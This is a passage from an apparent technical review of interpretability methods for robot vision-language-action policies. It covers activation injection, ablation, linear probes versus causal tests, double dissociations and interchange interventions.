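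Jin and colleagues changed the height of a lift by scaling single features in π0.5's action expert. Multiplying one feature by 1.5 raised a bowl 6.1 cm higher, and multiplying another by the same factor in a different task increased the lift height by 7.2 cm. Every trial still succeeded. One of these features came from the random sample, so a feature can influence a movement without ranking highly on any of their measures. On a real robot told to approach red or yellow chips, suppressing selected features in the expert's last layer left the gripper further from the correct chips, but they could not reliably choose which colour the robot approached.

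### Removing whole layers

Grant and colleagues also set entire layers to zero. In X-VLA, zeroing any single layer stopped the policy from completing any task. The same was true of each of the 16 layers in GR00T N1.5's action generator and each of the five layers they tested in OpenVLA-OFT. SmolVLA could often still complete tasks with a layer of its action expert zeroed. Its average success ranged from 19% to 77% across the four sets of tasks, compared with 41% to 88% when intact.

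These numbers are a poor measure of what the layers contribute. In the policies that failed, Grant and colleagues zeroed the residual stream, which erases the results of the layer being tested and of all earlier layers. In SmolVLA they zeroed only what the feed-forward part of one layer adds, which left the rest of the stream intact. They acknowledge this difference and treat the failures as an upper limit on each layer's importance.

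### Replaying another task's activations

Their main experiment replaces activations instead of removing them. In *activation injection*, a researcher records a layer's activations during a successful rollout of task A. She then runs the policy in a different scene with the instruction for task B, and at every time step $t$ overwrites the live activations with the recorded ones:

$$H_t^{B} \leftarrow H_t^{A}.$$

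In π0.5, Grant and colleagues did this at the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, for all 50 action tokens. They then checked whether the policy's movements were closer in direction to the recorded rollout or to a normal rollout of task B. The movements were closer to the recorded rollout in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, and the arm completed task B in only 2.6%.

| Policy | Success at task B | Followed the recording, near-ties left out | Followed the recording, near-ties counted |
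|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 0.0% | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

For X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, the last column uses the gripper's direction of travel instead of the full command, so it isn't strictly comparable with the column before it. Still, only π0.5 stays above 90% on both measures. Injection reliably stops the other policies from doing task B, but how often it makes them do task A depends on the measure.

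For π0.5, several controls rule out that any large disturbance would have the same effect. Injecting random activations of the same size at the same layers produced movements that resembled the recording no more often than chance (45.5% of 200 episodes). The whole path was closer in shape to task A's in 87% of episodes, though only in 46% for the set of long tasks. The score is fairly lenient, since 87% of episodes still counted as following the recording when Grant and colleagues shuffled the recorded time steps.

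They conclude that the expert holds a "coordinate-bound motor program", meaning a movement tied to fixed places in the workspace and not to the objects in view. But the design of the experiment almost guarantees this result in π0.5. After the last layer, nothing remains except the step that turns activations into a movement. Once the recording has overwritten that layer, the camera images can no longer influence the output. In their own analysis, the final movement comes out as

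$$x = a_A + (\epsilon_B - \epsilon_A),$$

where $a_A$ is the recorded movement and $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$ are the random noise from which the policy started in each rollout. With the same noise, the movement matches the recorded one exactly. The injected policy is in effect a tape player, and a tape would ignore the scene whether or not the original policy did.

Weaker injections leave the live scene some influence. When Grant and colleagues mixed recorded and live activations equally, 34 of 35 episodes still followed the recording. With a quarter recorded, only 4 did, although success at task B still dropped from 97% to 54%. Mixing at two successive layers gives the recording more weight than these fractions suggest. If the last layer mostly passes on what it receives, an equal mix at both layers produces a signal that is about 75% recording ($0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$), and a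 quarter at both produces one that is about 44%. The switch from one task to the other therefore happens roughly where the recording begins to outweigh the live signal.

Tests that don't intervene on π0.5's activations give better evidence that it relies on fixed positions. On a benchmark that moves the objects, its success rate falls from above 90% to between 8% and 38%. Grant and colleagues also found that naming a different object in the instruction, with the scene unchanged, had no significant effect on where the gripper ended up.

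### The same replay on a robot arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the injection on a real arm, a UR10e, with a version of π0.5 that they had trained on seven tabletop tasks. The model succeeded in 76% of normal trials. They recorded activations while the arm put a soft toy in a bowl and while it stacked a grey block on a blue one, then injected each recording under the other task's instruction. Here they also reused the recorded noise, because without it the override was weak and the gripper commands were too large.

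With the block recording and the toy instruction, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 trials. With the toy recording and the block instruction, it did the toy task in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Without injection, the arm never did the wrong task in 49 trials, and with random activations it did so once in 48 trials.

The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials with injection, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper there, whether or not anything was there. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them neatly but in the wrong order. Without injection, the same policy reached for the moved object, so on this arm the fixed coordinates came from the recording, not from how the policy normally works.

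### Goals in the backbone, movements in the expert

Grant and colleagues propose that the backbone selects the goal and the action expert generates the movement. In SmolVLA, injecting activations recorded during another task into the expert made the arm follow that task's movement in 78.6% of episodes, often reaching for the wrong place. Injecting them into the backbone had this effect in only 25.6% of episodes, and more often left the arm stalled. The difference fits their proposal, but the expert is also closer to the output, so an injection there would be harder to override regardless of its content.

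A linear probe can classify the kind of instruction a policy has received with over 99% accuracy, yet the instruction often seems to have little effect on what the policy does. When told *not* to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 trials. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT completed 96% of the tasks in a set where the scene makes the goal clear, but only 12% in a set where the same scene allows several goals. π0.5 depended more on the instruction (32% and 6% without one), and SmolVLA failed all 500 trials on the first set. These results support the claim that most of these policies rely on the instruction mainly when the scene leaves the goal open. An earlier version of *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, based on three models, made the stronger claim that vision was completely dominant.

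A further experiment gives better evidence about the backbone than the injections do, because the rest of the policy still has to find the object and produce the movement. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words of the same length, then edited one backbone layer to make its activations resemble those under the real instruction. These are the results for π0.5:

| Input to the policy | Completed the chosen task |
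|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler words | 12 of 150 |
| Filler, with the average activations from the real instruction | 137 of 150 |
| Filler, with a single direction added | 113 of 150 |
| Filler, with a random direction of the same size | 6 of 150 |
| Filler, with the edit for another task | 2 of 150 |

Edits of this kind also worked in X-VLA, GR00T N1.5 and SmolVLA, but not in OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert. In SmolVLA, a single direction shared by all the instruction's tokens had no effect, and each token needed its own edit. So the form of the goal differs between policies even when it is represented in the backbone. The edits replaced a missing instruction, and Grant and colleagues did not test whether they could override a real one.

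The edits to π0.5 worked at layers 2 and 5 of the backbone. In a pilot experiment, edits at layers 9 and 13 had no effect, even though a probe for the goal was most accurate at layer 13. By those layers, other tokens may already contain the relevant information from the instruction, in which case changing the instruction's own tokens would come too late.

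## Does a network use the sensorimotor information that can be read from it?

The failed goal edits at layer 13 of π0.5's backbone show that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that editing the layer will change the movement. A network can also use a variable that a linear probe cannot read.

### Four combinations

If a unit's activation is the distance to the target, $d$, but its outgoing weights are all zero, the unit is readable but unused, like unit 5 in the small reaching network. Training is unlikely to remove such a unit, since it causes no errors. If the unit instead feeds the commanded speed with a weight of 0.4, the arm slows down as it approaches the target, and the network uses the distance.

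It takes two units to build a variable that the network uses but a linear probe misses. Suppose the gripper's camera is sometimes upright and sometimes upside down. Unit $A$ is +1 if the target appears on the right of the image and −1 if it appears on the left. Unit $B$ is +1 if the camera is upright and −1 if it is upside down. The side on which the target really lies is the product $AB$:

| Target appears on the | Camera | $A$ | $B$ | Target really lies on the |
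|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | upright | +1 | +1 | right |
| left | upright | −1 | +1 | left |
| right | upside down | +1 | −1 | left |
| left | upside down | −1 | −1 | right |

If the four rows are equally common, knowing $A$ alone says nothing about the real side, and neither does knowing $B$ alone. No weighted sum of the two does better, so a linear probe has an R² of zero. But four ReLU units in the next layer are enough to compute

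$$\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-A-B) - \mathrm{ReLU}(A-B) - \mathrm{ReLU}(B-A)\big],$$

which is +1 when the target is on the right and −1 when it is on the left. An arm that follows this number always moves the correct way.

| | The network uses the variable | The network does not use it |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe reads it | A unit with activation $d$ and outgoing weight 0.4 | A unit with activation $d$ and outgoing weight 0 |
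| A linear probe does not | $A$ and $B$, with the four ReLU units after them | $A$ and $B$, with outgoing weights of 0 |

These labels apply to one layer at a time. A researcher who probed every layer would find the target's side, because it can be read perfectly from the four ReLU units even though it can't be read from $A$ and $B$.

### Units that classify well and units whose removal hurts

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of how closely the information that can be read from a network matches the information it uses. They studied the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each class of image, such as "bookcase" or "junco" (a bird), they sorted a layer's units into 16 equal groups by how much more active the units were for that class than for others, and by how active they were overall. They fitted a linear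 probe for the class to each group, then set the group to zero and counted how many places the correct answer fell in the network's ranking.

The probes did well on units that were much more active for the class than for other images, and also on units that were much less active for it. Removing the less active units had no effect on recognising the class. Most of the damage came from removing the units that were both the most selective for the class and the most active overall. In one layer of AlexNet, removing that group lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, removing some other groups also impaired recognition. The units on which the probes did well therefore only partly overlapped with the units whose removal impaired recognition.

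Some of this mismatch probably comes from the ablation itself. A unit that is inactive for juncos and active for everything else helps to identify juncos, but setting it to zero on a picture of a junco changes nothing because it is already at zero. The network might instead mistake other pictures for juncos, but Hayne and colleagues scored only pictures of the class in question. Zeroing also removes a larger constant from very active units, which could explain why overall activity predicted the damage so well. The study therefore shows that probe accuracy is a poor guide to the effect of zeroing a group of units, but not that most of the information probes can read goes unused.

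### Asking for a different object

Robot policies allow a more direct test, since a researcher can change what the robot should do and see whether it does it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene fixed and changed the object named in the instruction. For example, they changed "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" to "pick up the milk and place it in the basket", with the milk in view and within reach.

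They tested π0.5, a newer version of GR00T, and two *world-action models*, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict future video frames. The simulated scenes came from LIBERO-Object, a set of ten tasks in which each scene has its own usual target. The table shows the share of trials in which the robot clearly went for each object and the share in which it completed the task with that object.

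| Policy | Went for requested object | Completed | Went for original object | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, simulated | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

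The instruction still had some effect on the policies. π0.5 completed 98.2% of the simulated tasks under its original instructions, so naming another object made it worse at picking up the usual one without making it pick up the other. A random sentence lowered its success rate to 64.9%. In LIBERO-Goal, where the tasks differ in their goals, a random sentence lowered it from 98.0% to 11.7%, and the other three policies' rates fell to between 4% and 12%. This fits the finding in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that prompts are easy to decode but affect behavior less than vision does when the scene makes the goal clear.

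Jiang and colleagues also looked for effects inside the networks by applying each policy's output step to the activations of intermediate layers, which gives a rough movement command at each layer. With the images and random noise held fixed, random sentences changed these commands most, naming another visible object changed them less, and naming an absent object changed them least. The measurements came from one successful rollout per policy. They show how much the commands changed, but not whether they changed towards the requested object.

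#### What the probes recovered

To test whether the request was still present inside the policies π0.5 and GR00T, Jiang and colleagues averaged each policy's activations over the instruction's tokens. They trained a linear probe to identify the requested object from these averages and a separate probe to identify the scene. There were 60 combinations of scene and request in simulation and 36 on the real robot. On held-out combinations, they report essentially perfect accuracy for the requested object and near-perfect accuracy for the scene, both before and after the policies' final training on these tasks.

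The result for the requested object is weaker than it sounds. The probe reads the tokens that spell out the object's name, and the rest of the sentence never changes, so a probe on the raw words would also score 100%. The result shows that the layers did not erase the name from its own tokens, but not that the name reached the tokens or layers that generate the movement.

More surprisingly, the scene could also be read from the instruction tokens. On the real robot, all six scenes had the same six possible requests, so the words gave no clue to the scene. This information must have reached the tokens from elsewhere in the network, most likely from the images. In simulation, each scene has a usual target, so identifying the scene also identifies that target. Probes could therefore read both the requested object and the usual one from the same activations almost perfectly. The robot nearly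 always went for the usual one, which could not have been predicted from probe accuracy.

#### Attention and training

Jiang and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of input contributes to the action generator through attention. For each input token, they added up the vectors that attention passes on from it, across all layers and heads, and took the length of the total. The share due to the instruction was:

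| Policy | LIBERO | RoboTwin 2.0 (two-armed tasks) | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 25.6–27.9% | about 1.7% | 9.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 18.5–23.4% | about 12% | 13.5% |

They describe the instruction's contribution as relatively weak. But the instruction's share doesn't track its effect on behaviour. A random sentence cut π0.5's success by about a third on both LIBERO-Object, where the share was around a quarter, and RoboTwin's standard scenes, where it was under 2%. A few tokens can determine which of two movements the robot makes without contributing much to the total length. The measure also counts anything the image tokens had already taken from the instruction as the images' contribution.

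In an example from π0.5, the target in the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot grasped it. Jiang and colleagues call the example representative but do not report how often this happens.

Finally, Jiang and colleagues compared the instruction's activations before and after the final training. They broke the activations into 12 components and measured how much of each component's variance only the scene could explain, and how much only the requested object could explain. From the second layer onwards, the balance shifted towards the scene in all 12. This matches the robots' behaviour, but a component can vary a lot without affecting the movement. They make no causal claim about either the attention or the components. A causal test would strengthen the information about the requested object in the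 activations and check whether the robot changes course.

### A goal differs from a joint angle

The requested object is a goal, given once in the instruction and fixed for the whole rollout. In LIBERO-Object, it can also be identified from the scene, so a policy trained on such data can pick the target from the scene and perform just as well. A joint angle, by contrast, changes constantly, and a controller that acted on the wrong one would soon miss. Jiang and colleagues' figures therefore do not show that policies ignore 90% of what they sense.

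The reason for the failure may also apply elsewhere. A policy can leave a readable variable unused whenever something else in the training data predicts the right movement equally well. For example, it may not use an object's position if the object hardly ever moves between demonstrations. It may also not use joint readings, because the cameras show the arm, or an earlier camera image, because the current one looks nearly the same.

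### Body readings that cameras partly replace

In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained versions of π0.5 with and without readings of the robot's body. The readings gave the position and orientation of the gripper and the movable base, and the state of the two finger joints. They tested the policies on 45 short tasks in simulated kitchens, with 50 rollouts per task.

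The average success rate was 54.6% without the readings and between 55.7% and 57.7% with them, depending on which of five methods supplied them to the network. Only the best method, which wrote the readings into the prompt as text, had a confidence interval that excluded zero gain. The cameras could evidently replace most of what the readings offered. But each version was trained with the same inputs it had in testing, so this comparison shows how necessary the readings are for the tasks. A policy trained with the readings might still rely on them heavily.

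To test whether trained policies rely on the readings, Zhao and colleagues zeroed the vectors that carry them, keeping the policies, image, instruction and random noise the same. They compared the resulting change in the command with the change needed to match a demonstrator's command. An alignment of 1 means the readings moved the command straight towards the demonstrator's, and 0 means they moved it at a right angle to that direction.

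| Where the readings enter | Size of change, relative to the change needed | Alignment | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone, current reading | 0.30 | 0.25 | about 97% |
| Action expert, current reading | 0.17 | 0.08 | about 100% |
| Action expert, last eight readings | 0.38 | 0.27 | about 97% |

The last column is estimated from the other two. If $m$ is the relative size and $c$ the alignment, the remaining error is $\sqrt{1 + m^2 - 2mc}$ times the original error, treating the averages as one typical case. All three policies use the readings, in the sense that their commands change when the readings are removed, but in a single step the readings hardly bring the commands closer to the demonstrator's. The estimate could be too pessimistic, because the demonstrator's movement may be only one of several good ones. Zeroing the vectors may also disturb the policy more than simply lacking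 the information would.

Recent history made a larger difference in 20 longer tasks of two or three steps each. When the readings entered the action expert, success was 28.2% with only the current reading and 39.0% with the last eight. A policy trained on eight copies of the current reading reached 30.8%, so most of the gain came from information about how the body had moved rather than from the extra inputs. The gain was smaller when Zhao and colleagues replaced the gripper's pose with joint angles (31.4% to 36.2%). Most of these comparisons used one training run per policy.

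In one of the longer tasks, the robot has to put down two items and then close a cabinet. Zhao and colleagues took the policy that receives eight readings and, without retraining it, replaced them with copies of the latest one. This changed the policy's command about five times as much at the boundary between two stages as within a stage. They interpret this as evidence that the policy uses its recent movement when the subgoal changes. But a motionless arm would also produce eight identical readings. MolmoBot seems to treat stillness as a cue to grasp or release, so this policy's command may likewise have changed because the copies made the arm appear to have stopped.

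### The previous camera image

An earlier image is an even clearer example of overlapping information. In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao (2026) studied Octo, a small policy that receives the current camera image and the previous one. They used 250 pairs of images from real robot recordings and examined only Octo's commands, without running the robot.

A linear probe on the tokens of the previous image predicted that image's content with an R² of up to about 0.4. Liao and Cao then subtracted the part of that content that could be predicted linearly from the current image and probed for the remainder. The best R² over 81 versions of the probe was 0.019. They conclude that the stored information about the past is a redundant copy of the present.

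The probe does not fully support this conclusion. These tokens are computed from the previous image, so in the early layers they almost certainly contain details that the current image lacks. The probe's input was only the averages and maxima over 256 image patches, which discard most of the information about where things are. The result shows only that these averages and maxima contain little information unique to the past.

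Their test of whether Octo uses the information doesn't depend on this probe. One layer at a time, they replaced the previous image's tokens with tokens from another recording and measured how much the command changed, after subtracting the variation due to Octo's own randomness. They did this both with the current image intact and with it blacked out.

| Layer | Change in command, current image intact | Change in command, current image black |
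|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.356 | 0.481 |
| 4 | 0.087 | 0.141 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| 11 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Up to layer 4, the previous image had significantly more influence when the current one was black. Blurring the current image or covering part of it made no significant difference. The swap also changed the command when the current image was intact (middle column), so blacking out the image increased an influence that was already there. This contradicts Liao and Cao's conclusion from these comparisons that the past is a fallback the policy uses only when it can hardly see the present.

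The policy could still be using the past even though the swap's effect falls towards zero in later layers. As with the late goal edits in π0.5, the tokens that produce the command may already have collected what they need. Blocking those tokens' attention to the previous image also had much smaller effects from layer 6 onwards. The probe's R² was still above 0.3 in the final layer, where the swap had no effect, so a plot of probe scores by layer would include layers where information about the previous image can be read but changing it no longer matters.

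Liao and Cao found the opposite pattern in CronusVLA, a policy with a different architecture. It relied less on the past when the current image went black, although the probe for unique past information scored about zero there too. The policies therefore used past information differently despite nearly identical probe results.

A probe on Octo's activations could tell with perfect accuracy whether a token belonged to the previous or the current image. But shifting the activations of the current image's tokens along the probe's direction did not increase the policy's reliance on the past any more than a shift of the same size in a random direction did.

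### Three ways to test for use

A researcher who finds that a variable can be read from a network's activations can erase it from the activations, change it in the world, or write a new value for it into the activations. The results of these three interventions support different conclusions.

| Test | If the behaviour changes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the directions that a probe finds | The variable matters, or something correlated with it does | The network may use another copy, or a form that the probe can't read |
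| Change the variable in the world | The network responds to it, or to something that changed with it, at an unknown layer | The network probably doesn't use it in that situation |
| Write a new value into the activations | The layer can affect the behaviour this way, but may not normally do so | The value may have the wrong form, come too late, or compete with another copy |

The tests can disagree when a network has just two copies of the distance. Suppose unit 1's activation is exactly $d$ and its outgoing weight is zero, while unit 2's activation is $d$ plus a little noise and its outgoing weight is 0.4. A probe fitted without a penalty puts all its weight on unit 1, because only that unit is exact. Erasing the probe's direction or writing a new distance along it leaves the movement unchanged, but moving the target changes the movement. This is because the distance affects the movement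 through unit 2, which has no weight in the probe.

Refitting the probe after each erasure would eventually reach unit 2. The MolmoBot experimenters erased distance this way, but they measured only what a probe could still read, not what the arm did, so their result doesn't show whether the network uses distance. Even repeated erasure would miss the target's side in the example with the upside-down camera, because a linear probe finds no direction to erase there. Repeated erasure can also remove too much. If distance and elapsed time rise and fall together in the recordings, erasing one removes much of the other.

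Changing the world changes every copy of the variable together, in whatever form the network holds it, so a null result is unusually informative. The same logic applies to instructions, although they are inputs rather than part of the scene. When Jiang and colleagues asked for the milk and the robot still picked up the ketchup, no hidden copy of the request could have determined the target. A positive result is less informative, because moving an object also changes its apparent size, its shadow and what it hides, and the test doesn't show which layer responds.

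Writing a value into a layer is the only one of the three methods that lets us predict the effect of one variable in one layer. If the layer holds the gripper's distance from the target and the policy uses it, writing "5 cm closer" should change the command by a particular amount, and "5 cm further" should change it the other way. The prediction needs care because the policy may correct for the false estimate, as when MolmoBot's wrist turned in the opposite direction to the angle written into it. Even a successful edit may push the activations along a path they never take without the edit, as clamping a neuron at a high value can.

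Combining two of the tests addresses several of these gaps. A researcher could move the target by 5 cm in the simulator and record the change in the command, then leave the target in its original position and edit one layer's activity to represent the same 5 cm shift. If the two changes in the command match over many positions, the layer very probably carries the distance that the policy acts on. If the edit has half the effect, other copies of the distance or other layers may account for the rest. The researcher has to compare the next command in each case, before feedback from the arm's movement affects the result.

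### What probes are still good for

Probes are still useful for choosing where to intervene first. Interventions are slow, because each one may need dozens of rollouts and a large policy has thousands of units and directions to test. By contrast, one set of recordings is enough to probe every layer for every measured variable. Hayne and colleagues suspect that linear probes have been useful in practice because the units they pick out overlap with the ones the network uses.

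Probe results can suggest which layers to test, but it is better to test several, including the first ones where the variable becomes readable. Testing only the layer with the highest probe accuracy would have missed the layers where edits to π0.5's goal worked.

Probes can also help diagnose failures, as Zhang and colleagues' probe did for misplaced grasps. Jiang and colleagues use their probes in a similarly limited way, to show that the instruction's own tokens still contained information about the request.

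A probe that warns of a failing grasp is useful for monitoring if its warnings are right, whether or not the network uses the information the probe reads. The progress probe described earlier identified failing runs well above chance, though there is no evidence that π0.5 acts on the same signal. Jiang and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who decoded the states of objects and actions from OpenVLA so that a separate reasoning system could monitor the robot.

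A monitor, by contrast, has to keep working when the robot fails, often just when variables that normally change together stop doing so. Monitoring a variable that the policy doesn't use is also risky. If engineers train the policy further, correcting errors in the movement will not require the network to preserve that variable, and the probe may stop working while the robot performs as well as before. Engineers would need to check the probe again after every update.

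## When is it right to say that a unit or a layer has a function?

Suppose a network steers a car from camera images. When a researcher sets one of its units to zero, the car misses nine out of ten left-hand bends but only one out of ten right-hand bends. Saying that this unit controls turning left would make several claims, and the experiment supports only some of them.

### What "this unit controls turning left" implies

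A claim about a unit's function has to name a specific variable. A unit in a driving network might carry the direction in which the road bends, the car's distance from the middle of the lane, or the commanded turn. On most roads these change together, but not when a gust of wind pushes the car to the right on a straight road and it has to steer left. In that case, removing the unit should stop the car from correcting its course if the unit carries the command, but should make no difference if it carries the road's direction.

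A claim that a unit has a function also covers some range of situations. Tests on bends in daylight at one speed provide evidence only about those conditions. A unit may contribute differently on different kinds of road, just as the worm's neurons contributed differently for different chemicals.

Saying that a unit in a driving network "controls turning left" suggests that it does little else. If zeroing the unit also makes the car brake late, the description is incomplete, but researchers will notice this only if they measure braking too. "Controls" also suggests that few other units have the same effect. If zeroing any one of fifty units in the layer spoils left turns, "contributes to turning left" is more accurate.

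Finally, the unit should still affect steering when its activity is set to a value other than zero. Zeroing it may only remove a constant push to the left, as some of Lillian and colleagues' ablations probably did. If the unit carries the steering command, giving it the value it has on a right-hand bend should make the car steer right.

Checking all of this takes a lot of work. A weaker claim is often enough, such as "zeroing this unit made the car miss most left-hand bends in daylight", which remains true whatever function the unit turns out to have.

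### Inferring function from damage

Many parts are necessary for an ability without being specific to it. Cutting a car's fuel line stops the car from turning left, but the fuel line doesn't control steering. This is a problem for the traditional argument in neuroscience that if damaging a part spoils an ability, the part's function is to produce that ability.

Harmless damage to a part also doesn't show that the part is unused, because another part may take over, as with the two units that could each close the gripper. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* describes this as typical of a *degenerate* system, one in which different parts can produce the same result, so only particular combinations of lesions cause a deficit.

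Neuropsychologists often use a *double dissociation* to get around the first problem. Suppose damage to part A impairs left turns but not right turns. Left turns may just be harder, in which case almost any damage would affect them first. But if damage to part B impairs only right turns, a difference in difficulty can't explain both results. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the usual conclusion, that the two areas are relatively independent in function. Its standard example is that damage to Broca's area, towards the front of the brain, impairs producing speech, while damage to Wernicke's area, further back, impairs understanding it.

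The paper also reports that critics have long disputed the assumption behind this inference, which is that the brain consists of separate modules. Without that assumption, a double dissociation is much weaker evidence. Suppose units A and B both support both kinds of turn, and a turn succeeds if it has at least 2.5 units of support:

| | Support for left turns | Support for right turns |
|---|---|---|
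| Both units intact | 5 (succeeds) | 5 (succeeds) |
| A removed | 2 (fails) | 3 (succeeds) |
| B removed | 3 (succeeds) | 2 (fails) |

This is a perfect double dissociation, but the threshold produces it from a modest difference in support. Each unit supplies 60% of the support for one turn and 40% for the other.

Larger networks can also produce a double dissociation by chance. Suppose a network has a hundred units, and each unit supports left turns and right turns by separate, random amounts that average 1% of the total support for that kind of turn. A turn fails if it loses more than 10% of its support. Removing ten random units costs each kind of turn about 10% on average, so each fails about half the time. Because the two losses are independent, about a quarter of these lesions spoil only left turns and another quarter spoil only right turns. A researcher who tried a few lesions would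 soon find a double dissociation in a network with no specialised parts.

Researchers have studied damage to artificial networks for decades. In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) write that an important strength of such models is that damaging them gives insight into patients' deficits. *Systemic neuropsychology* refers to a substantial literature showing that distributed networks can produce double dissociations without separable components.

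Patients can also show opposite deficits after damage to a single pathway. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* examines 30 patients with damage to the left arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that connects language areas. Across these patients, scores for naming pictures and repeating words had a correlation of 0.73. But one patient named 95% of the pictures and repeated 60% of the words, while another named 28% and repeated 100%. Someone who saw only these two patients might conclude that the tasks use separate pathways.

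A double dissociation shows that the two abilities depend on some parts to different degrees. But to find out whether the parts are specialised, a researcher needs to measure how much each ability declines after many different lesions, rather than rely on two striking cases.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

One can test methods like these on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) chose the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, in an Atari games console. They used a simulation that tracks all 3,510 of the chip's transistors while it starts up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

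Jonas and Kording removed the transistors of a simulated microprocessor one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these were needed only for Donkey Kong, so the usual interpretation of a lesion experiment would make them "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this finding grossly misleading, because transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, and one game may need an operation at startup that another doesn't.

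Recording the transistors' activity was also misleading. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five they displayed had no direct connection to brightness. They suspect that the rates differed between stages of the game. Probes have the same problem with correlated variables. An analysis of all the transistors together found components that followed the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory. These signals are real, but finding them explained little about how the chip computes.

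The chip is in one respect an unusually hard case for lesion studies, because it is a general-purpose machine. The games are programs stored outside it, so no transistor could have been specific to Donkey Kong. A network trained only to reach holds its task in its own weights, but a VLA that performs many tasks on instruction is closer to the chip. In π0.5's action expert, intervening on features that Jin and colleagues picked for one task harmed other tasks about as much, much as removing certain transistors stopped every game.

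Jonas and Kording acknowledge that lesions could have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. The claim that a transistor "starts Donkey Kong" fails at least two of the requirements for saying that a unit "controls turning left", because starting Donkey Kong is not a variable inside the chip and three games are a narrow range of situations.

A better experiment might test whether a particular wire holds the carry in an addition. In binary, 01 + 01 = 10, and the lowest digits produce a carry of 1. If the researcher replaces the value on the wire with its value during 01 + 00, where the carry is 0, the chip should output 00 instead of 10. The opposite swap should make 01 + 00 give 11 instead of 01. If the wire passes this test for many pairs of numbers, it functions as the carry. A wire that the chip needs only in order to start would fail.

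A researcher has to think of the carry before testing for it. Jonas and Kording say that testing the right structure would be reasonably easy if we had a way to hypothesise it, but that the set of possible models of a brain is enormous. This is less of a problem for controllers, because physics and geometry suggest candidates such as distance, joint angle and contact force, though a network could still rely on combinations that nobody has named.

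### Swapping a value instead of deleting it

The carry experiment is an example of the standard that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, develop into a general theory. They start with an algorithm that a person can understand, whose variables might be "target position" and "distance", and match each variable to some part of the network. The algorithm is a faithful simplification if the two respond in the same way to matching interventions. In symbols, the requirement is

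$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

for every allowed intervention $i$. Here $L_i$ is the state of the network after the intervention, $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the state of the algorithm after the matching intervention, and $\tau$ translates network states into values of the algorithm's variables.

The main intervention is a swap, which Geiger and colleagues call an *interchange intervention*. The researcher runs the network on a *base* input but gives one part the activation it would have on a different, *source* input. She then makes the matching swap in the algorithm and compares the two outputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree.

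Their example is a task with four shapes. The answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". Replacing the first pair's result with the result from an input whose first two shapes differ should change the answer to "true", because both results are then "no match". They built a small network by hand in which four units hold the result for the first pair and four others hold it for the second, and the network gives the same answer as the algorithm after every swap.

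A reaching controller shows what this test requires beyond ablation. Suppose an arm moves along a line at a commanded speed of $0.4(t-p)$, where $t$ is the target's position and $p$ is the hand's. In network A, unit 1 carries the gap $t-p$, and the output multiplies it by 0.4. In network B, unit 1 carries $t$, unit 2 carries $p$, and the output subtracts $p$ from $t$ before multiplying by 0.4. Both networks command the same speed for every input.

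Let the average target position be 20 cm and the average hand position 10 cm. With the target at 30 and the hand at 10, both networks command a speed of 8. Setting unit 1 to its mean lowers the command to 4 in both, so this ablation can't tell them apart. The researcher now swaps in unit 1's value from other inputs to test the claim that it carries the gap:

| Source input | Command if unit 1 carries the gap | Network A | Network B |
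|---|---|---|---|
| Target 30, hand 25 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Target 15, hand 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Target 20, hand 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Network A is consistent with the claim in every swap, and network B in only one. The bottom row doesn't distinguish them because the hand is in the same place in the base and source inputs. A researcher who always started the arm from the same position would wrongly conclude that unit 1 carries the gap in both networks. Network B is consistent with a different claim in every swap, that unit 1 carries the target's position.

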